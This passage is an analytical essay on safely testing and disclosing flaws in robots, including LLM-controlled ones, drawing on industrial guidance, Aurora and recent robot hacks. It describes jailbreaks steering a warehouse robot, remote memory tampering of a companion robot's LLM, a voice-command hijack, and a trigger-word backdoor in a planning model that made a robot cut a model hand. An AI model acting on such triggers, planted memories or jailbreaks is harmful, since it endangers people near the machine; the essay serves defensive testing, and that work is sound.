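Standards and laws have begun to treat tampering with safeguards as a safety problem. ISO 10218:2025, the revised international standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. Its two parts, one for robot makers and one for the companies that install robots, now include cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects safety. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not cover household robots. Steinberg and Gal point out that it also does not address attacks that work through the meaning of what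 an LLM reads or hears.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding law and will apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and their machines will have to record evidence of interventions in that software. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation.

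The duty to protect software applies well to an attack like Triton, in which intruders reprogrammed a safety controller. It applies less well to a jailbreak, because a misled LLM can send the warehouse robot into the forbidden zone without anyone altering its software, so a log of software changes would be empty. The broader duty to withstand malicious attempts seems to cover jailbreaks, since published experiments have made them easy to foresee. A manufacturer that relied on the LLM's refusals would struggle to argue that this duty did not apply.

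## Tests on systems in daily use

A security test can cause an accident on a working system even if it involves no attack. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes three such accidents. In one, someone ran a ping sweep on a network that controlled nine-foot (2.7-metre) robot arms. A ping sweep sends a short message to every address on a network to see which ones reply. One arm, whose controller was on standby, became active and swung about 180 degrees. Luckily, the person in the room was out of its reach.

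At a chip factory, a ping sweep meant only to list the computers on the network froze a production system and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. A gas utility hired consultants to test its office network, but they strayed into a part connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

A ping contains no command, so nobody could have predicted from the pings that an arm would move. Duggan points out that control systems often have old processors and slow networks, and that sloppy programming can stay hidden until a scan triggers it. A language-controlled robot may have similar faults, and testing it adds a different danger, because a tester's message may be an order that the LLM interprets correctly and the robot carries out.

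### Safer ways to get the same information

Duggan would first ask why anyone needs a penetration test, and whether it would find weaknesses that the expected attackers could use. An ordinary IT test searches the network for computers, then for the services they run, and then for known flaws in those services. On a working control system, Duggan prefers to find the computers by reading the records that switches and routers already keep, following cables by hand, or listening to existing traffic. Testers can check on each machine which services it runs, or scan a duplicate. To find known flaws, they can look up the software's version number in CVE, the public numbering scheme for security vulnerabilities.

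Duggan expects these methods to provide most, if not all, of the same information. That is believable for an inventory, but testers cannot look up a flaw that nobody has published. Duggan wants them to search for such flaws on test equipment. During any assessment of the live system, operators must know about the work and be ready to respond. If manual control is possible, someone who can take over must be present.

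CPNI has similar rules for production systems. The team mostly watches traffic and events, and gets permission before each activity. Before attacking a component, the team asks whether staff can isolate it for a while, and postpones the test if they can't. The owner also agrees not to change the system during the assessment without telling the team.

To give an isolated component realistic input, CPNI suggests recording its normal network traffic before disconnecting it, then using the recording offline. A PLC tested this way has no real sensors or actuators attached, so a bad command can't move anything. The test still poses some risk to the plant, because a backup controller may be slow to put back into service.

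Test rules that protect the plant can also leave its weaknesses undiscovered. CPNI warns that administrators often exclude old or fragile items from a test, although those items may stay in use for years. If the warehouse robot's owner excludes a maintenance tablet because it crashes easily, the testers should report that they did not test the tablet, rather than that the robot passed.

### What current guidance changes

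The current edition of NIST's guide, by Stouffer and colleagues, extends the earlier guidance from industrial control systems to all operational technology, which makes it easier to apply to robots. Its advice on changes to a system follows the same principle as Duggan's. For example, staff should test patches on an offline system and never test changes to hardware, firmware or software on live systems. This still leaves room for live assessments that change nothing, such as listening to traffic.

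Stouffer and colleagues also want operators to know about planned remote activity and to have clearly labelled connections that they can quickly unplug. They warn that passive methods can also have side effects. Collecting logs can slow a device down or fill its storage, and intrusion detection software needs testing before installation in case it disturbs the plant.

The next edition may cover duplicates in more detail. In its call for comments, NIST proposed guidance on digital twins and suggested moving the guide's list of incidents to web pages that it could keep up to date. The call contained no draft text. Between 2005 and 2023, the guidance grew in scope, but its basic advice on live systems changed much less.

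### The same rules on a language-controlled robot

Each industrial rule has an equivalent for robots, but the closest public trials used simulations, photographs, laboratories or machines without a language model.

| Industrial rule | Equivalent for a language-controlled robot | Closest public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to existing traffic and read logs | Read recorded orders, plans, rejected commands and stops | A researcher watched traffic from working robot vacuums, with no language model reported |
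| Use recorded traffic on a disconnected duplicate | Replay recorded orders, images and positions on a spare robot | Lee and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on LLMs in a simulated control room |
| Test a controller with no real outputs | Give the LLM live inputs, but save its commands to a file instead of sending them to the motors | Samarakoon and colleagues tested models on photographs of a robot's workspace and moved no arm |
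| Have operators ready to take manual control | Keep someone beside the robot with an emergency stop | Laboratories commonly do this, but on test robots |
| Get permission for each step | Approve each test message and check what the LLM stores in memory | None of the robot studies reports this on a working robot |

As far as the public record shows, the middle column is therefore still only proposals for language-controlled robots in daily use. Companies may carry out some of them privately.

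Reading logs is the easiest place to start. Suppose the map check in the warehouse rejected 40 destinations inside the forbidden zone last month. Without sending the robot a message, the owner would learn that the LLM regularly gives dangerous orders and that the map check has been stopping them. To find out who caused each order, the owner would need records of the time, device, user and outcome, with all clocks synchronised, as Stouffer and colleagues recommend.

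A log with no forbidden commands is harder to interpret. If the LLM handles *n* independent orders of the same kind without issuing a forbidden command, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such commands is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean orders, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. This limit applies only to orders like those in the log, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses words to mislead the LLM.

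Replay lets testers add hostile messages safely, but the recording does not change in response to the LLM's commands. If the robot turned left at a junction in the recording and the LLM under test orders a right turn, the next camera image will still show the corridor on the left. From then on, the LLM responds to events that its own commands would not have produced. Replay therefore gives good evidence of the first command that differs from the recording, and progressively worse evidence of anything after it. Testers could continue from the first differing command in a simulator.

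Running an LLM without authority over the motors, which engineers often call shadow mode, has the same limitation. A shadow LLM could run in the warehouse for weeks while the usual system drives the robot, and the owner could count how often the shadow LLM would have chosen a place inside the zone. This would be a sensible check before replacing one LLM with another, but it wouldn't show how people react to the new LLM's choices, because they would see only the old one's. The connection to the motors also has to be physically absent or blocked by separate equipment, because if the LLM were only instructed not to move the robot, the safety of the test would depend on the component being tested.

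Some industrial rules are harder to meet with a robot. A chemical process may give an operator minutes to take over, but the warehouse robot moves at 1.5 metres per second. If the person with the stop button takes one second to react and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels about 2.6 metres before stopping. Someone watching from across the hall is not an adequate safeguard for a test near the line.

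Approving each step is also more complicated when the LLM has a memory, because a message sent during an approved test at night could affect an order the next morning, after the testers have gone home. They would need to save the memory before the test, restore it afterwards and check that the restoration worked. Keeping the configuration constant can be difficult too, because a company that runs the LLM in the cloud may replace it during an assessment. Testers should at least record the version used in each trial.

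The cloud creates another problem for tests on duplicates. Unlike CPNI's component, which is disconnected from the network, a spare robot often needs the same cloud service as the robots in use. If that service doesn't properly isolate the robots from one another, a test on the spare can reach the others. Two recent cases involved this kind of weakness.

### The Shark vacuums

In July 2026, a researcher known as tokay0 published details of a flaw in robot vacuums from the American appliance maker SharkNinja. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the cloud service gave some vacuums overly broad permissions, so someone with one vacuum's credentials could control another. The researcher used the flaw to move a second vacuum, and sent commands only to machines they owned. They had bought two, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

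The researcher then watched traffic in one region of the cloud service for 24 hours. CyberInsider reported more than 10.5 million messages from roughly 1.5 million devices. About 674,000 of the devices, or 44%, sent a response associated with the command function. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says that the researcher observed these vacuums and did not test them individually. The count is therefore good evidence that many vacuums had the function, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have controlled every one of them.

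Success on the two purchased vacuums didn't prove that the whole range was vulnerable, because another Shark vacuum, running older firmware, had stricter permissions, according to CyberInsider. The researcher needed some information about the other machines to estimate the scale of the problem, and observing the fleet provided it.

The accounts differ on how the 674,000 devices were counted. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, describes them as "responding to a command probe", which could mean that someone had sent them a message. That would make the count an active scan of strangers' machines, much like the sweeps that caused the accidents in Duggan's report. But CyberInsider and Modern Robotics describe watching traffic, and Vacuum Wars explicitly separates observation from testing, so Rogerson's wording is probably imprecise.

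Watching traffic may be safe for the machines but still harm their owners. For example, SharkNinja customers' messages could reveal when they use their vacuums. The plant owner in Duggan's report agrees to the assessment, whereas none of these accounts mentions permission from SharkNinja or its other customers. SharkNinja was better placed to count the affected machines because it ran the service and could have checked its own records. According to Tom's Hardware, the researcher says the company had the report as of 1 March.

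Reports of the Shark case do not mention a language model. The flaw concerned who could send commands, not how the robot interpreted them. A language-controlled robot could have the same flaw in its cloud service, and an attacker who could send commands straight to the motors wouldn't need to jailbreak the language model.

### Energize Lab's talking robots

The other case involved a language model. In October 2026, The Verge published an investigation of Eiliko, a small companion robot from Energize Lab. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 robots. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles.

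To check whether this worked for a new user, a Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names the reporter as Sean Hollister. When Hollister asked the robot whether it shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal obtained the full transcript within minutes. An LLM can produce such a reply without any information about the security of the company's servers, so asking a robot about its own security is no substitute for inspecting the system.

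Azdoufal then remotely changed the memory of Hollister's robot and the way its LLM responded. The robot called Hollister by the wrong name, described a crash that had supposedly killed the reporter's parents, and said the Earth is flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, after Hollister reconnected it to the internet at Azdoufal's request, the robot gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

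These tests changed what one robot said, with the buyer's consent. TechSpot's account describes no altered movement. Azdoufal's statement that an attacker could change the whole fleet at once is an inference, and a reasonable one if the same access worked for every robot. Testing it would have exposed thousands of children to the altered responses. The safeguards still partly worked, so a tester who had asked only about strangers' cars could have wrongly concluded that the robot was safe.

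The researchers were less careful with other people's data than with other people's robots. Azdoufal searched the database for the word "suicide" and retrieved passages from users who had asked about death. The search showed how sensitive the records were, but the transcript of Hollister's own conversation demonstrated access without anyone having to read a stranger's words. A count of the records would have been enough to estimate the size of the exposure.

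Remote changes to memory would be more dangerous in a robot whose movements an LLM directs. For example, a false record that the forbidden zone no longer applied could lead the LLM to plan a route through it. Testers could enter such a record on an isolated duplicate and see whether the map check still rejected the route, without altering the memory of a robot working among people.

### When a test reaches the wrong machines

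Azdoufal had already seen a test of one robot spread to others. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Azdoufal set out to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a video game controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The assistant was not part of the vacuum. The servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* notes that the machines visible in the demonstration to The Verge included the journalist's own review unit.

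The gas utility's consultants had a similar problem in reverse. They meant to stay on the office network but reached the control system because nothing effective separated the two. In both cases, the testers' intentions did not limit what the test could reach. If a plan allows commands to only one robot, a technical restriction should therefore enforce that limit, such as a separate cloud account that the company has checked cannot reach any other robot. If testers find they can reach the rest of the fleet, they already have their most important result and should stop.

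An attack that spreads on its own would be even harder to contain. Modern Robotics reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme took control of a Unitree G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range, and that a compromised G1 could pass the attack to another one nearby. He tested this on two robots in one room, which shows that the attack can spread but not how quickly it would spread in a factory. Nobody could responsibly measure that on working humanoids, because the tester would lose control over which robots the attack reached.

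### What only a live system shows

A live assessment is still worth doing, and CPNI recommends a careful one at every production site because none of the assumptions behind a laboratory copy apply there. At the warehouse, testers might find that staff have moved the marked zone without updating the map, or have bypassed the cut-off device because it kept tripping. They might also see visitors giving the robot orders, or find a supplier's forgotten remote connection. A laboratory copy would include these faults only if someone already knew about them.

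The assessment can also show whether staff and monitoring systems detect unusual activity. CPNI suggests checking whether the network's sensors detect the testers' ordinary activity. To test the staff's response, the team could show them a false alarm while the robot is parked and its motors are disconnected. This could reveal whether staff know whom to call, though it wouldn't reproduce the stress of dealing with a moving robot.

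CPNI says another advantage of testing the real system is that testers can see an exploit's physical effect. That advantage is largely theoretical, because in the same guide CPNI forbids testers to exploit active systems. CPNI also makes too strong a claim when it says a live assessment will "definitively" show what an attacker could do, since it admits that the team can't test much of the control system for fear of crashing it.

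Nearly everything that only the live system can reveal is visible without an attack. If a test requires the robot to move, the owner can often wait until the building is closed, clear everyone out and use the ordinary controls to send the robot towards the line where the cut-off device should stop it. This tests the device on the actual floor without anyone having to mislead the LLM. The owner can repeat the test after replacing the brakes or changing the load.

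An active attack during working hours would add little to this, because it could hardly be repeated often enough. A cut-off device that fails once in every 20 attempts would still pass a single test 95% of the time. The owner would need 59 successful stops in a row, under comparable conditions, to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%. A team can run that many tests in an empty hall, but sending the robot towards people 59 times would be indefensible.

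## Demonstrating danger without causing it

Testers who find a dangerous flaw still have to persuade someone to fix it. A plant manager may accept that an intruder could crash a computer, yet doubt that software could wreck a heavy machine or injure anyone. CPNI gives two reasons to develop a working exploit. The first is that a successful one removes any doubt that the weakness is real. The second is that some flaws turn out not to be exploitable, and a team that has tried to exploit them can give the owner better advice on repairs.

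By 2005, Duggan's report had described a robot arm that swung because of a stray message. That was an accident, which an owner could blame on bad luck or old equipment. Two years later, US government researchers destroyed a generator on purpose.

### The Aurora generator test

Idaho National Laboratory wanted to show industry that a cyberattack could damage equipment as badly as a physical attack, according to Control Global's *18 years later*, by the engineer Joe Weiss. Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack* points out that people already knew cyberattacks could ruin computer hardware, but not whether they could ruin large infrastructure. To find out, the laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sacrificed a 27-ton, 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. The test, known as Aurora, took place on a range where engineers can test full-scale infrastructure under realistic conditions,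 according to the Office of Senator Risch (2016).

Peterson (2014) quotes a DHS weekly report that describes a "large scale validation test" completed on 4 March 2007. "Validation" is a fair description, because officials already took the flaw seriously. At a hearing in October 2007, Representative Michael McCaul recalled a closed-door briefing on the flaw in about January (House Committee on Homeland Security, *To Secure the Electric Grid*, 2009).

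The researchers attacked a replica of a power plant's control system. In the video, the generator shakes, smokes and stops. Destroying it made sense because people doubted that an attack could cause physical damage. If the researchers had stopped once they controlled the equipment, a sceptical engineer could still have said that the generator would survive.

The test was less informative about the power grid. According to figures given at the hearing, the United States and Canada had more than 800,000 megawatts of generating capacity, about 356,000 times the output of the test generator. Sources told CNN that the same attack would work on the huge generators that supply the country's electricity. They may be right, but they inferred this from engineering knowledge, and the video could not confirm it. An attack on a replica also could not show how easily an outsider would reach the controls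 of a particular plant.

Experts disagreed about the danger from the start. Tim Roxey, who led the private sector's response, told the committee that some people were calling the problem insignificant because it was hard to exploit, while others took it seriously. Control Global's *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents* (2020) was still defending the test's validity 13 years later. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) argues that popular accounts lead readers to think the researchers demonstrated malware. An owner who drew that conclusion might buy better malware protection and leave the generator exposed.

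### What the video changed

The laboratory made the video for top US policymakers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Concerned over Threats to Electrical Grid*. CNN obtained it and published it in late September 2007, leaving out certain details at DHS's request. CNN described the video as previously classified, but this is doubtful because Roxey testified that DHS had kept the information at the lower level of "for official use only" so that private companies could act on it.

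Politicians reacted quickly. Within three weeks the committee held its hearing, and two of its members asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to investigate how well power companies had protected themselves. Less dramatic evidence had prompted less action. Another witness described a rejected job applicant in Australia who had used a radio transmitter to release about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage. That attack did real damage, yet the committee's chairman complained that DHS had been working on a national strategy for control systems since 2005 and had delivered nothing.

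The video had much less influence on repairs. DHS briefed the nuclear industry in late February, before the generator test, and the industry decided at that meeting to act. On 20 September, a week before CNN published the video, the industry reported that it had completed 100% of the work. Roxey's written statement suggests that the figure covered only the first set of measures, due within 60 days, and not the longer-term ones. Still, the most thorough response began with a private briefing for people who had the knowledge and authority to act on it.

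Before the video came out, electricity companies had also received a voluntary advisory, issued in June by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's standards body. Kelliher (2008), in *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security*, reported on more than 20 interviews that FERC staff had held with these companies, most lasting six to eight hours. None had ignored the advisory, but their responses varied widely and all wanted more technical information. About 15 months after the advisory, according to Dingell in *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*, a FERC audit of 30 companies found that only two or three had adequately dealt with the problem. Both reports can be true, because a company can take a warning seriously and still do too little or repair the wrong thing.

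Secrecy was probably part of the reason. NRECA, the association of rural electricity cooperatives, presented testimony from a member of a NERC security committee who first heard of the flaw in March 2007. DHS barred this member from sharing even the unclassified information with the association's key staff or the cooperatives. Doubts about the remedy may also have slowed repairs. According to Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*, the Defense Department later supported two utilities that installed protective hardware, partly to show that the hardware would not make the power supply less reliable.

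The secrecy ended in 2014, when DHS received a request for documents about an unrelated cyberattack called Operation Aurora and, SecurityWeek reported, mistakenly released more than 800 pages about the generator test. Utility Dive notes that the pages included the locations of sensitive infrastructure. Withholding details had given the utilities seven years to make repairs, but it had also made the repairs harder.

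### Ways to limit a demonstration

There are several ways to demonstrate a danger without putting anyone at risk. Each of them leaves something unproved, as the warehouse robot shows.

| Limit | In the warehouse | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop once control is shown | Make the robot turn on the spot in an empty hall | Whether the robot would carry out a harmful order |
| Prove the links separately | Show in a simulator that the LLM chooses a forbidden destination, then use the ordinary controls to drive the robot over a line | Whether the links work together, and how often |
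| Sacrifice equipment | Let an old robot hit a barrier | Whether other models would behave the same way |
| Use a dummy | Put a padded figure with a force sensor in the robot's path | Whether the robot would recognise a person, and how badly it would hurt them |
| Withhold details | Publish the result and the repair, but not the wording of the attack | Whether independent researchers get the same result |

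Stopping a test before the dangerous step works better on a PLC than on an LLM. A PLC does not screen instructions for harm, so a tester who can change a harmless setting can usually change a dangerous one. An LLM may turn the robot on the spot for anyone who asks and still refuse to drive it at a person. Testers have to give the LLM a harmful order to test that refusal. They can make this safe by marking a temporary forbidden zone where nobody works. If the robot enters the zone, they have shown that the rule against entering it does not hold.

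If the testers bypass the LLM and control the motors directly, a harmless movement is enough to demonstrate the danger. They should stop there, since a robot that can drive across a hall could clearly also drive into someone.

CPNI advises proving the steps of an attack separately, mainly to save time. It calls combining them into one exploit "busy work" that generally reveals no further weaknesses. Once the owner trusts the team, CPNI considers it enough to show that a flaw crashes a program, without developing an exploit. However, proving each step separately does not show how reliable the whole attack would be. If three independent steps each work 90% of the time, the complete attack works only about 73% of the time.

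Tests with dummies can make a robot look more dangerous or safer than it is. A scanner that stops the wheels for any obstacle will react to a mannequin as it would to a person, but a camera trained to recognise people may ignore a plastic figure, so a robot that hits the figure might have stopped for a human. A camera may also recognise a standing mannequin but miss a worker crouching behind a shelf. Testers should check how the robot's sensors respond to the dummy before they draw conclusions from a collision.

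Testers can choose between these limits by asking which step in the attack the owner doubts. At Idaho, the owner doubted the physical damage, so the researchers had to break something. The owner of a warehouse robot is more likely to doubt that the LLM would give the order or that the safeguards would let it through, and testers can settle either question without the robot hitting anything.

### The mannequin in Shanghai

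In 2025, researchers took over a humanoid robot on stage at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), a post on a technology blog, says that they exploited a security flaw in the robot's built-in AI agent by speaking to it. In less than three minutes, the hijacked robot compromised a second one that was not connected to the internet. On the researchers' command, the hacked robot walked to a mannequin and punched it to the ground. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, a trade press brief, also describes the takeover and its spread to other robots.

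The researchers got in through speech, but the robot threw the punch after they had taken full control. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a flaw in an AI agent can give an attacker access to the rest of a robot. It does not show that anyone could persuade the robot's language model to hit a person, because the model's willingness may no longer have mattered by then. A blog post is weak evidence for details such as the three minutes, which would in any case be the time taken by an attack that the team had prepared in advance.

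The fall looks violent, but a light push could have caused it. A 10-kilogram mannequin on a base 30 centimetres deep will topple under a steady push of about 12 newtons at a height of 1.2 metres, which is slightly more than the weight of a litre of water. The robot may have hit much harder than that, but only a force sensor could have shown whether the blow would have injured someone.

Using a mannequin kept a person out of the robot's reach. Judging the other precautions would require knowing how far away the audience sat, whether someone held an emergency stop, and whether the stop would still have worked on a hijacked robot. These precautions matter even when nobody is attacking the robot. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) records a humanoid that malfunctioned during a public demonstration in Chengdu and injured an elderly spectator.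 A team that plans to hijack a robot in front of an audience should separate the two with a barrier the robot cannot cross.

The account of the result also changed as others repeated it. In the blog post, the second robot was offline, but Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* says attacks could spread to robots "not actively in use", which could suggest machines that were switched off or idle. The security company cites the event to support its statement that the risks are "no longer theoretical", and recommends its own threat intelligence services to robot owners. Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit* describes a 2025 conference talk by researchers who take over humanoids themselves. It is more careful and says that weaknesses "could allow" attackers to turn a robot's physical abilities into a weapon.

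### A toy knife and a model hand

Researchers at Binghamton University demonstrated a different kind of attack by planting a backdoor in a language model that plans a robot's tasks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that the team presented the attack, called MuTRAP, and a defence against it in two papers at IROS, a major robotics conference, in October 2026.

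The robot's ordinary job was to slice an apple. The planner turned a spoken request into a short series of steps, such as finding the apple, finding the knife and cutting. When the request contained a trigger word, the robot cut a model of a human hand instead. The knife was also fake, so it could not have cut off a finger if someone had reached in.

These were sensible precautions, and the physical part of the demonstration was worth doing. It showed that the software between this robot's planner and its arm would accept a hand as a target, which a written plan to cut a hand could not have shown. The result doesn't prove that a robot with a force limit or a sensor for people would have done the same, and such a sensor may not detect a model hand on a table as a person.

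The demonstration also started with the backdoor already in place. An attacker would first have to tamper with a model's training and get a robot maker to use that model. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports that the attack worked almost every time in tests, but this success rate does not measure how often anyone could complete that first step. Koetsier also quotes one of the researchers as saying that the demonstration shows the threat "can be fatal". Because the demonstration used a toy knife and a model hand, that claim is an inference, though a reasonable one for a robot with a real knife and no other safeguards.

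The model behaves normally without the trigger, which is the most worrying feature for testers. The owner could try thousands of harmful requests, see the model refuse them all, and never find the backdoor. A separate check on the plan could still stop the attack, for example by letting the robot cut only items on a fixed list of foods. The Binghamton team's defence relies on a language model, and the team says this defence might catch such an attack. Presenting a defence along with the attack was good practice even if this one fails, because utilities had trouble working out how to respond to Aurora.

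### Whether dramatic footage is worth it

Critics reasonably argue that such footage exaggerates the danger. DeGeurin's article mentions the fake knife, but its headline is about robots slicing off fingers. Many people will see only the headline or a short clip, without the conditions that limit what the result means. An owner who believes the clip may ban a useful robot, and an engineer who notices the toy knife may dismiss a real weakness as a stunt.

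The other common objection is that footage teaches attackers, which depends on what the footage contains. The published Aurora video showed a generator shaking, and CNN had left out details that DHS considered sensitive. Control Global's *What is Aurora and why is it a risk to grid reliability* (2012) still withheld technical details five years after the test. A video that shows a researcher's screen, or includes the sound of a working voice command, would be far more useful to an attacker. The mannequin's fall alone reveals almost nothing. It may encourage someone to look for the flaw, but so could a written announcement of the same result.

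Politicians acted within weeks of seeing the generator smoke in the Aurora video, which supports the usual argument for dramatic footage, that people ignored the undramatic reports. The evidence from those who had to make repairs points the other way, because the nuclear industry acted on a briefing, while most of the audited electricity companies still lacked adequate protection a year after the video came out. Footage cannot make up for the lack of a legal duty or instructions. Kelliher blamed the inconsistent responses on voluntary measures and asked for more legal authority.

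It therefore makes sense for robot testers to begin with a private demonstration for the maker's own engineers, who can inspect the set-up and ask for a repeat. In 2007, Roxey similarly advised the government to bring in industry experts early to check the researchers' conclusions. Public footage is easier to justify if the maker does nothing, or if a regulator needs to see the problem. The test conditions should then appear in the footage itself, because people will share the clip without the paper. A caption could say, for example, that the knife is a toy and that the researchers had already altered the model.

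## Telling makers and the public about flaws

Testers who find a flaw have to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed or announced time. The delay gives the maker time to prepare a repair before attackers learn of the flaw, but meanwhile owners keep running their machines without knowing about it. Industrial engineers argued about this in public in 2011 and 2012, and robot makers and researchers are now having a similar argument.

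### A cancelled talk and a mass release

In May 2011, Dillon Beresford of the testing company NSS Labs planned to present flaws in Siemens PLCs at TakeDownCon, a security conference in Dallas. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011), he withdrew the talk and its attack code at the last moment, after discussions with Siemens and ICS-CERT, the DHS team that handled flaws in control systems.

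Another speaker wrote on Twitter that DHS had banned the talk. Beresford said the officials had only asked for it to be canceled. The chief executive of NSS Labs said it was canceled because it could endanger human life and because a remedy proposed by Siemens had failed. Infowarrior's *SCADA hack talk canceled after U.S., Siemens request*, a mailing-list copy of a news report, quotes both men. The failed remedy is the stronger reason. If it had worked, plant owners could have applied it on the day of the talk. Without it, the talk would have given attackers a method while owners knew only that they were exposed.

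DHS said it did not encourage anyone to release sensitive details before a tested solution was available. The conference organiser agreed, and invited Beresford to speak in October if he thought the flaws had been fixed. This left the judgement to him rather than to Siemens, which had an interest in calling its own repair adequate.

In *SCADA Security Vulnerability* (2011), Dale Peterson, the control system specialist who later wrote about the Aurora documents, found it hard to believe that Beresford had not understood how serious the flaws were until just before the event. Three weeks later, Peterson (2011) argued that the intervention had backfired by turning a small or moderate story into a cause célèbre. He was probably right about the publicity. But attackers could learn from the headlines only that a flaw existed, not how to use it, so the delay may still have protected some plants.

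Siemens attributed the findings to "special laboratory conditions" and unlimited access to the protocols, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Security expert blasts Siemens for downplaying SCADA threat* (2011). Beresford replied that the company was playing the flaws down. Siemens had a point that the controllers may be easier to reach in a laboratory, which may lack a plant's firewalls, but this didn't show that the controllers were sound. CPNI also advises assuming that a determined attacker already has inside information, which weakens Siemens's complaint about access to the protocols.

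On 10 June, about three weeks after the cancelled talk, Siemens released a patch for some of the flaws. ICS-CERT's *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 PLC Vulnerabilities* (2011) confirmed that the patch worked and said that work on the other flaws continued. Another alert, ICS-CERT's *Siemens SIMATIC Controllers Password Protection Vulnerability*, reported that some of the flaws also affected three other lines of Siemens controllers. Beresford presented the flaws publicly that summer, according to ICS-CERT's newsletter (2011). The delay had therefore given Siemens time to fix some of the flaws and allowed more affected products to be identified. If the talk had gone ahead in May, owners of the other three lines would not have known they were at risk, although attackers might well have tried the same methods on their equipment.

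Project Basecamp took the opposite approach and published flaws without first giving the makers time to repair them. In January 2012, at a conference run by Peterson's company Digital Bond, volunteer researchers released details of flaws in PLCs and similar devices from several leading makers, along with attack tools for a widely used testing program. Peterson argued that the makers had known for years that many of these devices would accept commands from anyone who could reach them over the network, and that plant owners would demand better devices only after seeing how easy an attack was.

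This argument is strongest for weaknesses in the basic design, because waiting another month for a patch makes little sense if the maker has no plan to write one. It is much weaker for releasing the tools, because a supervised demonstration could have shown owners the danger without also giving a tool to people with no skill and no plant to protect. The release exposed owners and people living near the plants to a risk they had not agreed to.

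### Deadlines and equipment that lasts 15 years

ICS-CERT's rule lay between these two approaches. If a maker did not respond, or would not agree to a reasonable repair schedule, the team could publish the flaw 45 days after first contacting the maker, whether or not a patch existed. CISA has since taken over this work and kept the same period in its coordinated disclosure programme, though a maker that cooperates can get longer.

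Researchers want a deadline for publishing flaws because without one a maker can postpone a repair forever. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* applies this argument to robots. The company, which specialises in robot security, publishes details of a flaw after 90 days, or sooner if the maker releases a fix. It copied this policy from Google. It says most robot makers ignore security flaws completely. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but some of the recent cases support the claim.

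Makers reply that they need time to find every affected product and to check that a patch will not stop a plant. The Siemens flaws show that finding the affected products takes substantial work. Plant owners want to hear about flaws early, because they can unplug a remote connection or keep people away from a machine long before a patch arrives. The exact method of attack is less useful to them, and publishing it puts them at greater risk.

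The age of industrial equipment complicates any deadline for disclosing a flaw. Stouffer and colleagues put the working life of industrial components at 10 to 15 years or more, compared with three to five for office computers. A deadline limits how long the maker has to release a patch, but a plant remains vulnerable until someone installs it, which may require an outage. If every plant stopped for maintenance once a year, on dates spread evenly over the calendar, only about one in eight would stop during any given 45 days, and about one in four during 90. Even a patch available on the first day would not reach most plants before the details became public.

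Some equipment will never get a patch. If a maker sells the same number of machines each year and supports each for five years, but customers keep them for 15, two thirds of the machines in use have no support. Extending the disclosure deadline from 45 days to 90 would not help their owners, who need to be told what to disconnect and will eventually need replacements.

Two disclosure dates would therefore make sense. On the first, the finder or a public agency would name the affected machines, the possible harm and any measures that reduce it. On the second, they would publish the attack method, once a reasonable share of owners had acted, or they would withhold it if other researchers could check the result without it. The first notice has to give engineers enough detail to act on, since the secrecy around Aurora left utilities unsure what to repair. Attackers may still work out the method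 from a patch or a vague description, so the second date cannot be years away.

### Unitree and Ghost Robotics

Three recent robot cases show how much depends on the maker. Two concern Unitree, which makes the Go2 robot dog used in the first jailbreak tests. The third concerns Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams.

| Case | Publication | Maker's reply | Repair |
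|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, four Unitree models | September 2025, after contact that spring | Little engagement | None by 20 September 2025 |
| UniBLEed, Unitree G1 EDU | 27 August 2026 | Quick response and $6,700 in bounties | Cloud service in July 2026; new firmware on 1 September, not checked by the finder |
| Vision 60, two sets of three flaws | 17 October 2025 and 27 July 2026 | No solution reported | None reported in either advisory |

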